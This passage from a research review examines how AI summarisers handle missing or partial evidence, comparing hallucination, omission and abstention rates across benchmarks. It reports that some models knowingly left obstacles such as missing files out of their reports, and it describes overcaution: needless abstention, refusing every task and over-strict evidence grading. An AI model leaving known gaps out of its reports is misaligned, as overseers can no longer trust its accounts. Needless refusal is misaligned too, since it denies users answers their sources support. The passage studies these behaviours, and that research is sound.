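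Summary length may also explain why the same model can look much worse in one test than in another. FaithJudge found unsupported content in 16.44% of Llama-3.3-70B's responses, well below most of the estimates in the table. But at the 4.4% sentence error rate found in the conversation notes, about 16.5% of four-sentence summaries would contain an error. Llama's sentences could therefore be equally reliable in both tests if the responses that FaithJudge checked were about four sentences long.

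### How far clinicians agree on the rate

The rate of unsupported sentences also depends on who labels them. Bedi and colleagues had two clinicians independently check summaries from three of the datasets. The table shows how many sentences each clinician and GPT-5 marked as unsupported.

| Dataset | Sentences checked | GPT-5 | Clinician 1 | Clinician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACI-Bench | 465 | 22 (4.7%) | 32 (6.9%) | 28 (6.0%) |
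| MIMIC-BHC | 228 | 14 (6.1%) | 12 (5.3%) | 6 (2.6%) |
| MIMIC-CXR | 79 | 4 (5.1%) | 3 (3.8%) | 2 (2.5%) |

In ACI-Bench, GPT-5 marked only 16 of the 32 sentences that the first clinician marked, so clinicians' sentence rates might give an estimate above 70% for those notes. In MIMIC-BHC, the first clinician's error rate was twice the second's, and they marked only four of the same sentences. For summaries of 17 sentences, the formula estimates that 60% contain an error using the first clinician's rate and 36% using the second's. The clinicians also disagreed about whether 6 of 16 summaries had any error.

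With only 15 or 16 summaries from each dataset, these samples are too small to establish which rate is right. They show that a difference of a few percentage points between sentence rates may come from the labellers.

The error rate also depends on what counts as a sentence. The software that split the 15 ACI-Bench notes counted at least 32 empty section headings as sentences, which lowers the error rate because an empty heading contains no claim to check.

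### The denominator of an omission rate

Omission rates for the same summaries also depend on what researchers count. In the five datasets used by Bedi and colleagues, summaries left out between 9.3% and 61.0% of the source sentences that GPT-5 labelled important. The rate was lowest for the X-ray findings and highest for the full notes from hospital admissions. The discharge summaries written from those notes had about a tenth as many sentences, so they had to leave out far more.

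The 15 ACI-Bench conversations that clinicians checked had 826 sentences, of which GPT-5 labelled 183 as important. The summaries left out 27 of the important sentences, which is 15% of the important sentences but only 3.3% of all sentences. A paper could accurately report either percentage as an omission rate, so readers can't compare omission rates of 3–4% and 47% without knowing the denominator of each.

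The rates of overgeneralised conclusions that Peters and Chin-Yee found are also hard to compare with rates from other studies, because they counted wording changes that many checkers would probably accept.

### Published rates compared

The table below gives the main rates with the unit, source length, checker and date. It also includes GPT-4o's rate in *FaithBench*, for which Bao and colleagues chose passages that were difficult for automatic detectors.

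| Test and models | Rate | Unit | Source length | Checker | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FaithBench*, GPT-4o | 40.0%, not counting questionable or benign additions | Summary | Median of 184 words | People | 2024 |
| Old HHEM leaderboard, leading models (Ecosyste.ms) | 0.6–1.1% | Summary | Short articles | HHEM | August 2025 |
| New HHEM leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Vectara) | 3.3% | Summary | Up to 32,000 tokens | HHEM | Late 2025 |
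| New HHEM leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro (Vectara) | 13.6% | Summary | Up to 32,000 tokens | HHEM | Late 2025 |
| FaithJudge leaderboard, selected models (*EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster*) | 6.3–20.7% | Response | Short articles | FaithJudge | 2025 |
| FACTS Grounding, 15 models (Cheng and colleagues) | 25.8–70.7%, including responses that don't answer the request | Response | Average of 2,500 tokens | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 | December 2025 |
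| FACTS Grounding, GPT-5.2 (The Aggregate Digest) | 23.8%, including responses that don't answer the request | Response | Average of 2,500 tokens | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 | March 2026 |
| Five medical datasets, Llama-3.3-70B (Bedi and colleagues) | 4.4–8.5% | Sentence | Averages of 8 to 359 sentences | GPT-5 | 2026 |

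## What summarisers do when source material is missing

Most tests behind published hallucination rates gave the model a complete document. In everyday use, a summariser often has only part of the evidence, and a model that makes few mistakes with complete documents may still handle missing material badly. How well it does depends largely on whether its input shows that something is missing. The examples in this table come from an invented council, Eastmere.

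| What is missing | Example | What shows that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The topic itself | A resident asks what the council decided about parking, but the minutes never mention parking | Nothing in the source matches the request |
| The end of the text | The software passes on only the first ten pages of the minutes | Perhaps a sentence that stops halfway |
| A whole file | One of four sets of minutes fails to load | Usually an error message |
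| One speaker | A phone recording has only the councillor's voice | Answers to questions that nobody asks |
| Earlier messages | A clerk wants a summary of this morning's chat, which continues last week's | References to people and plans that the chat doesn't explain |
| Restricted documents | The council's legal advice is in an annex that only councillors may read | Nothing, unless the software or another document mentions the annex |

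### Topics that the source never mentions

In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) tested what five models do when a user asks about a topic the source doesn't cover. They used sets of 2 to 10 news articles or conversations, each about 750 words long. In 250 examples, they asked for the main points on a subtopic that fitted the general theme but none of the documents discussed. They instructed the models to reply "No insights found" if nothing was relevant.

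Llama 3.1 (70B) abstained most often, for 71.08% of the requests about news. GPT-3.5-Turbo abstained least often, for 20.65% of the requests about conversations, and wrote a summary for the other 79.35%. GPT-4o wrote a summary up to 44% of the time. Models generally abstained less often when they had more documents, especially with conversations, although Llama's rate fell by less than 8%. A larger set probably contains more material close to the topic, which makes it easier to write something plausible.

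All five models date from 2024, so current models may abstain more reliably. The abstention rate is also an incomplete measure, because a model that replied "No insights found" to every request would score 100%. A fair test has to include requests that the model can answer.

Some of the unwanted summaries may have been faithful. When the topic did appear in the documents, Belem and colleagues counted up to 45% of the points in news summaries and 75% in conversation summaries as hallucinated. But they counted any point that didn't match their list of correct points on the topic, whether or not the documents supported it. They then checked more than 700 points by hand and found that most errors were too general to be useful or ignored the instructions, for example by covering a different topic. Fabrications made up less than 9% of each model's errors on news.

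If the minutes don't mention parking, a model could likewise write a faithful summary of what the council decided about bus lanes, and the resident still wouldn't know that parking was missing from the minutes.

### One side of a conversation

Smart glasses and earphones can record only their wearer, which matters in American states that require every speaker's consent. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Ebert, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model can summarise a conversation from one speaker's words, and whether guessing the other speaker's words first helps.

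Researchers took four collections of two-person dialogues and hid one speaker's turns in each dialogue. Claude then wrote three summaries of each dialogue: one from the one-sided transcript, one from a transcript in which Claude had filled in the missing turns, and one from the full dialogue. For each missing turn, Claude received everything the other speaker had said up to then, that speaker's next turn and the length of the missing turn. It was told to write "xxxx" for any detail it couldn't know, such as a time.

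Five people and GPT-4o scored the summaries from 1 to 5 on each of five qualities:

- coverage of the key information
- the flow of the dialogue
- accuracy
- how clearly the summary conveyed the purpose and outcome
- the balance of details from the two speakers

GPT-4o also ranked the three summaries. It then measured precision and recall for the two written without the real missing turns, using the full-dialogue summary as the standard. Precision is the share of a summary's details that match the standard.

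The summaries of full dialogues were best, as expected. GPT-4o generally chose summaries written straight from the one-sided transcript over those written after filling in the missing turns. The direct summaries had higher precision in every collection and usually similar recall. The human judges tended to find that filling in the turns improved the flow and the balance between speakers but made the summaries less accurate.

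Accuracy suffered because Claude's guesses were often plausible but wrong. In Candor, a collection of unscripted video calls, a clear majority of human judges preferred Claude's version of a turn in 40% of cases and the real version in 11%. But when GPT-4o rated how closely Claude's versions matched the meaning of the real turns, the average was 1.61 out of 5. The summariser can't distinguish an invented turn from the real conversation, so it may repeat any wrong details the turn contains.

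Filling in the source can also mislead an automatic checker. A checker that compares the summary with the filled-in transcript will find support for things that nobody said. It would need the original one-sided transcript to catch them.

There were two exceptions. Filling in the missing turns raised recall in MultiWOZ, a collection of written dialogues about bookings and enquiries, perhaps because a booking agent's replies are fairly predictable. It also improved summaries of complete Candor calls, which were at least ten times as long as the other dialogues. For excerpts of about 25 turns from the same calls, the one-sided transcript again gave better summaries.

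Ebert and colleagues conclude that good summaries don't require reconstruction, and their results mostly support this. But the scoring was lenient about details missing from the one-sided transcript, because judges were told not to mark a summary down for using "xxxx" in place of a detail. A summary could score well for reporting that someone had booked the "xxxx" train, although the person who booked it would want to know the time.

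Telling Claude to leave blanks made it invent less when filling in missing dialogue turns. In MultiWOZ, the instruction raised its average score for avoiding invented details from 3.14 to 4.71 out of 5, but in the two spoken collections the score rose by less than 0.3.

### Earlier messages

In a long group chat, the missing evidence is often in messages that the summariser didn't receive. Suppose someone asks for a summary of the last few minutes, which include the message "Let's tell her we're cancelling the second one." To explain this, the summariser needs to know who "her" is, what "the second one" is and why the group is cancelling it.

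Min and Song (2026), in *Don't Scroll Back*, call these contextual gaps and sort them into three types. A referential gap is a pronoun or other reference with nothing to refer to. An attribute gap is a missing property or state, such as what someone prefers. A relational gap is a missing connection, such as the reason for a decision.

Their test has 900 excerpts from 35 long dialogues. Each excerpt is 1,024 tokens long, about five minutes of conversation, and follows 7,000 to 160,000 tokens of earlier conversation. Three language models marked the gaps in each excerpt and the earlier messages that would fill them, and the researchers kept the labels that a majority agreed on. Each method could then add at most 1,024 tokens of earlier material, called the memory, to the excerpt before a model summarised it.

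A common approach is to search the history for passages that resemble the excerpt. This tends to find messages that repeat what the excerpt already contains. Min and Song's system, ReMEMBER, instead searches for what the excerpt leaves out:

1. A small language model finds messages that belong in the summary but make no sense on their own.
2. For each one, it writes a search query describing the evidence needed, without guessing the answer.
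3. The system searches the history by wording and by meaning, then selects the most relevant messages from the passages it finds.
4. It adds messages for each gap in turn until the memory is full, so that one gap can't take all the space.

The table shows how often each kind of memory contained the evidence for a gap, and how often the summary then filled the gap. The last three columns are shares of all gaps of that type.

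| Memory | Gaps with evidence in memory | Referential gaps filled | Attribute gaps filled | Relational gaps filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the right messages | 100% | 80% | 74% | 73% |
| Whole history | 84% | 36% | 37% | 21% |
| ReMEMBER | 70% | 57% | 47% | 52% |
| Search for similar passages | 54% | 46% | 34% | 26% |
| Most recent messages | 41% | 37% | 27% | 23% |
| Running summary of the history | 36% | 27% | 21% | 13% |

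ReMEMBER took about four seconds to build a memory, compared with less than one second for the similarity search. ReMEMBER helped most with relational gaps, probably because the reason for a decision may share few words with the decision. The running summary did worse than keeping the latest messages, apparently because repeated shortening removed the details that mattered.

Giving the models the whole history, which was exempt from the 1,024-token limit and contained most of the evidence, led to poor summaries. The three summarising models were small (at most 9 billion parameters), and larger models would probably make better use of a long history. Even with exactly the right messages, these models left 20% to 27% of gaps unfilled, so supplying missing evidence doesn't guarantee that a summary will use it.

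Faithfulness scores did not reflect any of this. Summaries written without any history scored highest, at 0.91 to 0.92, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 for ReMEMBER. A summary that repeats "They are cancelling the second one" is faithful to the excerpt, even if the reader can't tell what it means.

A summary can also note a gap that can't be filled, for instance by stating that the messages give no reason for the cancellation. None of Min and Song's measures rewards this, even though ReMEMBER failed to find the evidence for about 30% of gaps.

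### Documents that access rules hide

Many companies let AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, search only the documents their users may read. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) tests whether such agents recognise and report that their evidence is incomplete.

The benchmark has 72 tasks, 24 in each of three areas. In due diligence, the system advises on whether a business deal should go ahead. In compliance audits, it assesses whether a company is ready for an audit. In security incidents, it advises on how to respond to a breach. Each task has six invented documents, one of which contains decisive evidence. In 58 of the tasks, the user is not allowed to read that document. In the other 14 the user is allowed to, so a system that always reports a gap will sometimes be wrong.

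In one task, the system must review liabilities related to a company called Westbridge MedTech and recommend whether a deal should proceed. An adviser's memo describes the deal as supportable, an update on the shared files describes the position as stable, and public disclosures show no serious problem. Based on these documents alone, the right recommendation is to proceed with caution. But an internal annex, which the user is not allowed to read, reveals an uninsured liability that makes blocking the deal the right recommendation.

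The system has evidence that something is missing, because a separate document that tracks the state of the work includes a note that it leaves out restricted internal material. The correct response is therefore to withhold a recommendation and give a gap report, a structured note of what is missing and what it affects. For Westbridge, the report should identify the liability annex as missing, name the restricted area it belongs to, and list the recommendation, risk summary and warnings as affected. For other tasks, the policy may allow a partial answer alongside the gap report.

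Tallam's main measure is:

unsafe completeness rate = incomplete tasks with an answer that appears complete and no correct gap report / all incomplete tasks

A system that gave no gap report and recommended proceeding with the Westbridge deal would raise this rate, even if every claim in its answer was faithful to the documents it had and accurately cited.

Three other measures cover whether the answer is correct given the user's access, whether the system correctly identifies if its evidence is complete, and how much of the expected gap report it provides. When the policy requires the system to withhold an answer, any answer counts as incorrect.

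Tallam first scored three fixed strategies. The ranges cover the three areas.

| Strategy | Unsafe completeness rate | Answer correctness | Gap-report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from the visible documents and never mention a gap | 1.000 | 0.583–0.667 | 0.125–0.292 |
| Always answer, but add a gap report when evidence is missing | 0.000 | 0.583–0.667 | 0.833–0.867 |
| Withhold the answer when policy requires it, and give a full gap report | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

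The first two strategies get the same marks for their answers, so answer correctness alone would not distinguish them. The third gets full marks because it follows the same rules as the answer key. It shows what a perfect response looks like, but gives little evidence of how hard it is for a language model to produce one.

Tallam then tested five language models on due diligence and compliance audits, and also tested the three Claude models among them on security incidents. Claude Haiku gave unsafe answers in 6 of the 21 incomplete due diligence tasks (28.6%), and GPT-4o in 1 of 21 (4.8%). Every other unsafe completeness rate was zero. The next table gives answer correctness, followed by gap-report quality.

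| Model | Due diligence | Compliance audits | Security incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.677, 0.740 | 0.617, 0.767 | 0.698, 0.792 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.586, 0.533 | 0.565, 0.533 | 0.673, 0.617 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.488, 0.376 | 0.584, 0.567 | 0.595, 0.563 |
| GPT-4o | 0.469, 0.650 | 0.333, 0.592 | Not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.417, 0.350 | 0.333, 0.379 | Not tested |

A system could achieve an unsafe completeness rate of zero simply by refusing every task. It would also get credit for tasks where policy requires it to withhold an answer. The fixed strategies' scores imply that 10 of the 24 due diligence tasks and 8 of the 24 compliance audits are of this kind, so refusing everything would give answer correctness of about 0.417 and 0.333 respectively. Llama's scores match both figures, and GPT-4o also scored 0.333 on compliance audits. These models may have refused every task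 in those areas, though other patterns of answers could produce the same averages.

Claude Haiku overstated its evidence in due diligence but was too cautious with security incidents, where it withheld 21.4% of the answers it could have given at least in part. Claude Opus did best in all three areas, but its reports of missing material still omitted or misidentified some gaps.

Each area has only about 20 incomplete tasks, so one answer changes the unsafe completeness rate by roughly 5 percentage points. Tallam also warns that models from different companies ran through different software, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. The documents are short, tidy and built from templates. A real company's files are messier, and a sentence about restricted material would be easier to overlook among hundreds of pages.

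### Obstacles that a model leaves out of its report

When a file fails to load, an agent usually gets an error message, so it can report the problem, but it may not do so. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that in two tests these models failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the main points of OpenAI's safety report on the models. The report describes the obstacles as "known", so the models had noticed them but failed to disclose them. The models otherwise performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's tests for unwanted behaviour, so a newer model doesn't necessarily disclose gaps more reliably than an older one.

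The tests examined agents' work, but an agent's final report is a kind of summary. It can mislead its reader just as a faithful summary of three meetings can mislead a resident who asked about four.

OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions in Codex, its coding agent, by adding instructions. Developers of summarisers could try a similar instruction, such as requiring every summary to list the files the model couldn't open. They could also have ordinary software add that list, since the program that loads the files can already detect which ones failed.

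### When nothing marks the gap

The Westbridge tracker shows that restricted material exists. Every other task in the benchmark also has a tracker, presumably for the same purpose. Real document collections often have no equivalent.

Without a tracker, a summariser can look for signs that material is missing. A memo may refer to an annex that isn't there, the page numbers may jump from 12 to 19, or the text may stop mid-sentence. ReMEMBER relies on similar signs when it looks for messages that make no sense on their own. The summariser can also check its sources against the request. For example, it may have only three sets of minutes for a question about four meetings.

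Sometimes the available documents contain no sign that anything is missing. Without the tracker, the visible Westbridge documents would consistently support proceeding with caution, and even a very capable model would have no particular reason to suspect an uninsured liability. The model could warn that other documents may exist, but that warning would apply to almost any summary, so readers would soon learn to ignore it.

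A summary would be more useful if it listed its sources. A lawyer who reads that the Westbridge recommendation is based on an adviser's memo, an update and public disclosures may notice that no liability annex is listed. The list helps only readers who know which documents to expect.

The software that selects the documents is better placed than the model to report what is missing. A program that cuts a text after ten pages can add a note that the original had forty. A program that applies access rules could report how many documents it removed and what they concerned. Tallam recommends keeping this information close to the answer instead of leaving it in technical logs, where the user is unlikely to see it.

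However, a detailed gap report can give away confidential information. A prospective buyer who reads that Westbridge's liability annex is missing learns that there is an annex about liabilities. A vaguer notice, such as "some internal documents are outside your access", would reveal less but make it harder for the buyer to judge whether the missing documents could change the recommendation.

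## What question-answering tests show about partial evidence

Much of the research on partial evidence uses questions with short answers, which are easier to mark than summaries. The results also bear on summaries, because a request to summarise what a source says about a topic is a question with a long answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, give the example of a request to summarise the reviews of five-star hotels in Mallorca. A model can do this properly only if its source contains reviews of five-star hotels in Mallorca.

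The comparison between question answering and summarising has limits. If a user asks for a summary of a document without naming a topic, no specific answer can be missing from it. A short answer is usually right or wrong as a whole, whereas a summary can report the half of the story that the source covers. Question-answering tests also tend to mark answers against the truth, so a model gets credit for correctly filling a gap from memory, even though the same answer would be an unsupported claim in a summary.

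### Sufficient context

Joren and colleagues call a source sufficient for a question if it contains enough information for a definitive answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the source adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. They can apply this label without knowing the true answer, and a source that gives a wrong answer can still be sufficient.

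The researchers labelled 115 questions by hand and found that Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the same label in 93% of cases. They then used Gemini to label three larger datasets and sorted models' replies into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. They concluded that large models usually answer correctly when the source is sufficient, but often give a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it isn't. Smaller models often gave wrong answers or abstained even with a sufficient source.

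The results for the hand-labelled questions fit this pattern less closely. Gemma 2 is the smallest of the four models in this table, all of which date from 2024.

| Model | Sufficient source: correct / abstained / wrong | Insufficient source: correct / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% / 1.6% / 14.3% | 9.6% / 50.0% / 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% / 4.8% / 12.7% | 23.1% / 61.5% / 15.4% |
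| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% / 11.1% / 3.2% | 9.6% / 53.8% / 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 71.4% / 3.2% / 25.4% | 9.6% / 55.8% / 34.6% |

When the source was sufficient, Gemma gave the most wrong answers and rarely abstained, while Claude abstained most. When it was insufficient, every model abstained on at least half the questions. The set has only 63 questions with a sufficient source and 52 with an insufficient one, so small differences mean little.

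Fact-checking tests also suggest that larger models are not always readier to answer. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave models the same evidence for 300 claims and asked whether the evidence supported each claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient. A 9-billion-parameter model classified 186 claims correctly, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family classified 156 correctly. The larger models in the test declined to decide far more often and were no more accurate when they did decide.

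Software around a model can also cause needless abstention. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), the same team examined 34 claims that a system had labelled "not enough information" although the dataset had a definite verdict. The model had received complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of these, and rules meant to catch badly supported verdicts overturned its decision on the other 18. In one of those 18 cases, the claim was that Labor Day can't honour workers' contributions. The model correctly reasoned that the evidence refuted this, but entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage backed that verdict, the rules replaced it with "not enough information".

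In the larger datasets used by Joren and colleagues, leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions whose source lacked enough information to answer them. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time. For others, the source gave part of the answer and the model supplied the rest from its training data. For example, one question asks which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* played in a television series, and the source lists the film's actresses but not their television roles.

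### Grading partial evidence

Under this definition, a source with one of the two facts that a question needs is labelled insufficient, just like a source with neither. This is a problem for summaries, because a summariser with three of four sets of minutes can do most of what the user wants. Joren and colleagues suggest that future work should replace the label with a score.

Zhang and Wu's Evidence Sufficiency Benchmark (2026) has five levels of evidence sufficiency instead of two, according to Mohammadi. One level covers partial evidence from which the answer can still be inferred. Zhang and Wu found that models answer too often when the evidence conflicts.

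Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, drop fixed labels and measure how often a particular model answers correctly from each set of evidence. Some of their questions need three facts from three paragraphs. They give the model none, one, two or all three of these paragraphs, and add irrelevant ones so that it usually sees three in total. The model therefore can't tell from the amount of text how much of the evidence it has.

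The goal is for a model's confidence to match its chance of success and to change as the evidence changes. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time with all the evidence and 10% with none. If it always reports 50% confidence, its confidence is right on average but doesn't help decide when to answer. Before training, the confidence of one large model, Kimi K2.6, predicted whether its answers were correct with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing. Training on evidence of varying completeness raised the AUC to between 0.79 and 0.84.

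This measure suits question answering better than summarising. A model that already knows a fact missing from the source is likely to succeed, so the measure counts the evidence as sufficient.

Jain and Garimella report in *Knowing What's Missing* that simple prompts asking a model whether it has enough information work for factual questions but often fail when the answer requires inference. They propose first asking the model to identify what is missing. A summariser could use that information to decide whether to answer and to tell the reader about gaps.

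### When the source gives only a general category

A source can be accurate and relevant but less specific than the question. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) give the example of a question about which disease the drug lovastatin treats. The expected answer is familial hyperlipidemia, an inherited condition, but the source mentions only hyperlipidemia, the broader category. In the Wikipedia articles and research abstracts they searched, 22.5% of the facts linking drugs to diseases appeared with the exact disease and another 13.3% with only its category.

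The researchers gave models a page about a drug and asked them to choose one of five diseases or "Not enough information to tell". In the main analysis, the wrong diseases were all closely related to the right one, so knowing the category often wasn't enough to rule them out. The table shows how often three models abstained, and how often they were right when they answered.

| Model | Abstained, page gives neither disease nor category | Abstained, page gives category | Answers correct, page gives category | Answers correct, page gives disease |
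|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.8% | 55.3% | 59.4% | 95.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 45.0% | 18.1% | 45.5% | 83.7% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 43.3% | 53.3% | 90.6% |

All three models abstained much less often when the page gave the category, and between 40.6% and 54.5% of their answers were then wrong (their selective risk).

Qwen's fall from 83.8% to 55.3% is misleading because the two figures come from different questions. Without any page, Qwen abstained on 59.4% of the first group of questions and 32.1% of the second. Reading a page raised its abstention rate by about 24 points in the first group and 23 in the second, so the category made almost no difference. The category made a much larger difference for the other two models. Averaged over all three, a page with neither name raised abstention by 28.5 points, and a page with the category raised it by 14.7.

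A second experiment avoids this problem by changing the page and keeping the question the same. Rayeed and colleagues took 130 pages that named the disease and made two versions of each. One replaced the disease's name with its category, and the other deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease. Qwen abstained on 70.0% of questions when the sentences were deleted and on 43.8% when the page gave the category. Across the three models together, giving the category lowered abstention by 17.4 percentage points.

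Wrong answers rose by only 5.1 points in this experiment, so correct answers made up the other 12.3 points. A developer who wants correct answers might accept the extra wrong answers in return. In a summary, however, even the correct answers would add claims that the source doesn't support.

The multiple-choice format probably makes the problem look worse than it would be in a summary. When the researchers removed the options, no model named the exact disease after reading a page that gave only its category. Depending on the model, 17.5% to 45.0% of replies gave the category, which counts as a failure to answer the question but would be correct in a summary.

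Attempts to fix the multiple-choice failures didn't work well. Qwen2.5-14B was no more accurate than the 7B version on pages with only the category. Filtering by confidence failed because the models' guesses often had high confidence scores. When the only information on the page was that the drug moxifloxacin treats pneumonia, all five models tested chose a specific bacterial pneumonia, with confidence as high as 100%. An instruction to abstain when the page gave only a broad category raised abstention by 15.2 points on those pages, but also by 9.1 points on pages that named the disease.

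Newer and larger open models also abstain less when they have partial evidence. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested four models on questions that require several facts. Some prompts had passages that were only on the right topic, while others had passages from documents that contained real evidence, but without the answer.

| Model | Abstained, passages only on topic | Abstained, partial evidence |
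|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 57.8% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3.5 (35B) | 41.8% | 27.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.9% | 21.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (30B) | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Partial evidence sometimes allows a reasonable inference, so not every additional answer was a mistake. In three quarters of the conditions, the conversation also contained a wrong answer the model had given earlier, so these rates don't show how often the models would abstain in ordinary use.

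*RefusalBench*, by Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), covers more than 30 models, including Claude 4 Opus and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers altered answerable questions and their sources to make the questions unanswerable. Some alterations removed a necessary fact, while others created a mismatch in detail, such as a question about a city's average income when the source gives two people's salaries. When given several documents, even leading models refused correctly less than half the time, and neither larger model size nor longer reasoning improved the results. But a refusal counted as correct only if the model also chose the right reason from six, so the models may have recognised more of the unanswerable questions than they were credited with.

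### Marking each part of a question

The task in Mohammadi's pilot study is closer to summarising, because a good reply has to report what the source covers and leave the rest unanswered. The study has five three-part questions on UK immigration, studying abroad and software. In one, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English score is required and whether an average of 70% is enough.

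Each of the five questions has six versions of the source, making 30 cases. Three versions cover a single part, two cover a pair of parts and one covers everything. The incomplete versions are meant to invite a wrong inference. For example, one includes the facts that a visa holder pays a health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement, but omits what the surcharge pays for, so a reader might conclude that healthcare is free for the whole family.

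A judge gives each part one of six verdicts. Five are in this table, and the sixth is for refusals on safety or policy grounds.

| | Source covers the part | Source doesn't cover the part |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers | Correct answer, or answer with an unsupported addition | Unsupported claim |
| Model doesn't answer | Unnecessary withholding | Correct withholding |

Mohammadi tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 (8B), running each case five times. The first prompt only introduced the source as reference material. The second added a short instruction to answer only from that material and to point out any part it didn't cover. Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged the replies, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 later judged them again.

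| Measure and judge | Haiku, no instruction | Haiku, with instruction | Llama, no instruction | Llama, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims, share of uncovered parts (Haiku) | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Unsupported claims, share of uncovered parts (Sonnet) | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Unsupported additions, share of covered parts (Haiku) | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
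| Unsupported additions, share of covered parts (Sonnet) | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.19 |

The instruction almost stopped both models from filling gaps from their own knowledge, which they did for most gaps without it. Both judges agree on this. The instruction had a small drawback for Llama, which then withheld 7% of the answers that its source did cover, while Haiku withheld none.

Most of the remaining errors were replies that overstated their sources. One reply gave 6.5 as the English score needed, although according to its source only most programmes require it. Another reply was an unqualified "no", although according to its source many job sites, not all, prohibit bots. Science summaries often drop such qualifiers too.

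These errors are also hard to mark. Mohammadi hand-checked 30 parts from the runs with the instruction, and agreed with Haiku on 20 and with Sonnet on 22. Most of the disagreements were about whether an answer had an unsupported addition. Mohammadi had misjudged some of them, including three close paraphrases marked as additions.

The choice of judge affected which model looked better. Without the instruction, Haiku as judge marked 54% of its own parts and 44% of Llama's as either correctly answered or correctly withheld. Sonnet as judge found almost no difference, with 30% for Haiku and 32% for Llama. Haiku may have favoured its own replies, but it also judged Llama's more leniently than Sonnet did. With the instruction, Haiku scored higher than Llama even with Sonnet as judge, by 90% to 81%.

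Mohammadi also tried RAGAS, which scores the share of claims that the source supports. It gave all 20 replies in the test a score below 1, including five that Mohammadi had found faultless. One reason was that it counted statements such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported. If a summary makes three supported claims about council meetings and adds that the minutes of a fourth are missing, it would score 0.75 by this method. Leaving out the warning would raise the score to 1, so optimising for RAGAS could produce a summariser that doesn't mention missing evidence.

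The study is very small, with only five questions. One person wrote them all and was the only human labeller, and both judges come from the same company. Running each case five times adds replies but no new situations. The 95% interval for Haiku's rate of 0.71 runs from 0.55 to 0.86. The effect of the instruction is large enough to trust despite these problems, but the differences between models are too small.

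### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

An instruction to abstain works much less well when the source contains a false answer. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters the same questions with different sets of five passages. In the "missing" condition, the passages were related to the question but none had the answer. In the "misleading" condition, Setiawan replaced the answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one and mixed that passage with four that had no answer. For instance, a passage about the singer Tami Lynn became one about Anne Archer.

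| Prompt | Answered, misleading evidence | Answered, good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only from the passages | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| The same, and abstain if they don't contain enough information | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| The same, but reason first about whether they do | 37.8% | 78.5% |

With the instruction to abstain, the models answered at most 1% of the questions whose evidence was missing, but 41.6% of those with misleading evidence. The instruction also made them answer fewer questions when the evidence was good. Slightly more than half of those lost answers had been wrong without the instruction.

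The result makes sense because the models were instructed to judge whether the passages contain enough information, and a passage with a false answer does. Setiawan also had the models answer from memory and abstain if that answer disagreed with the one from the passages. This cut answers from misleading evidence to 13.3%, but the models then answered only 33.4% of the questions with good evidence.

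With the instruction to abstain, 63% of the answers to misleading evidence repeated the false name. A summary that did the same would be faithful but wrong. Most of the other answers were also wrong, but the passages didn't support them.

Setiawan's first prompt may also help explain Mohammadi's results. It gave no rule for when to abstain, but it restricted the models to the passages and required a format that let them answer or abstain. With this prompt, Llama and Qwen answered fewer than 4% of the questions with missing evidence. Mohammadi's models had neither the restriction nor the choice at first, and filled most gaps. But the restriction isn't always enough. Joren and colleagues also told models to use only the supplied text, and the models still gave many wrong answers when that text was insufficient.

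### Too much caution

A summariser can also understate what its source supports. *CalBrief* (2026) tests this in scientific briefings, where a language model draws conclusions from research and grades how well the evidence supports each one. Human reviewers rated the support for 61 conclusions as moderate. A method designed to make the grading more careful gave only 2 that grade. It graded the support as weak for 22 and uncertain for 16, and graded the other 21 as having insufficient evidence.

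The method often marked conclusions down for lacking evidence they didn't need. A conclusion about how a system performed on one dataset could get a lower grade because nobody had tested the system in real use, even though the conclusion made no claim about real use. A summariser that applied the same standard to the Eastmere minutes might refuse to report what the council decided in March because it didn't have the minutes for April.

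## When refusing is better than answering

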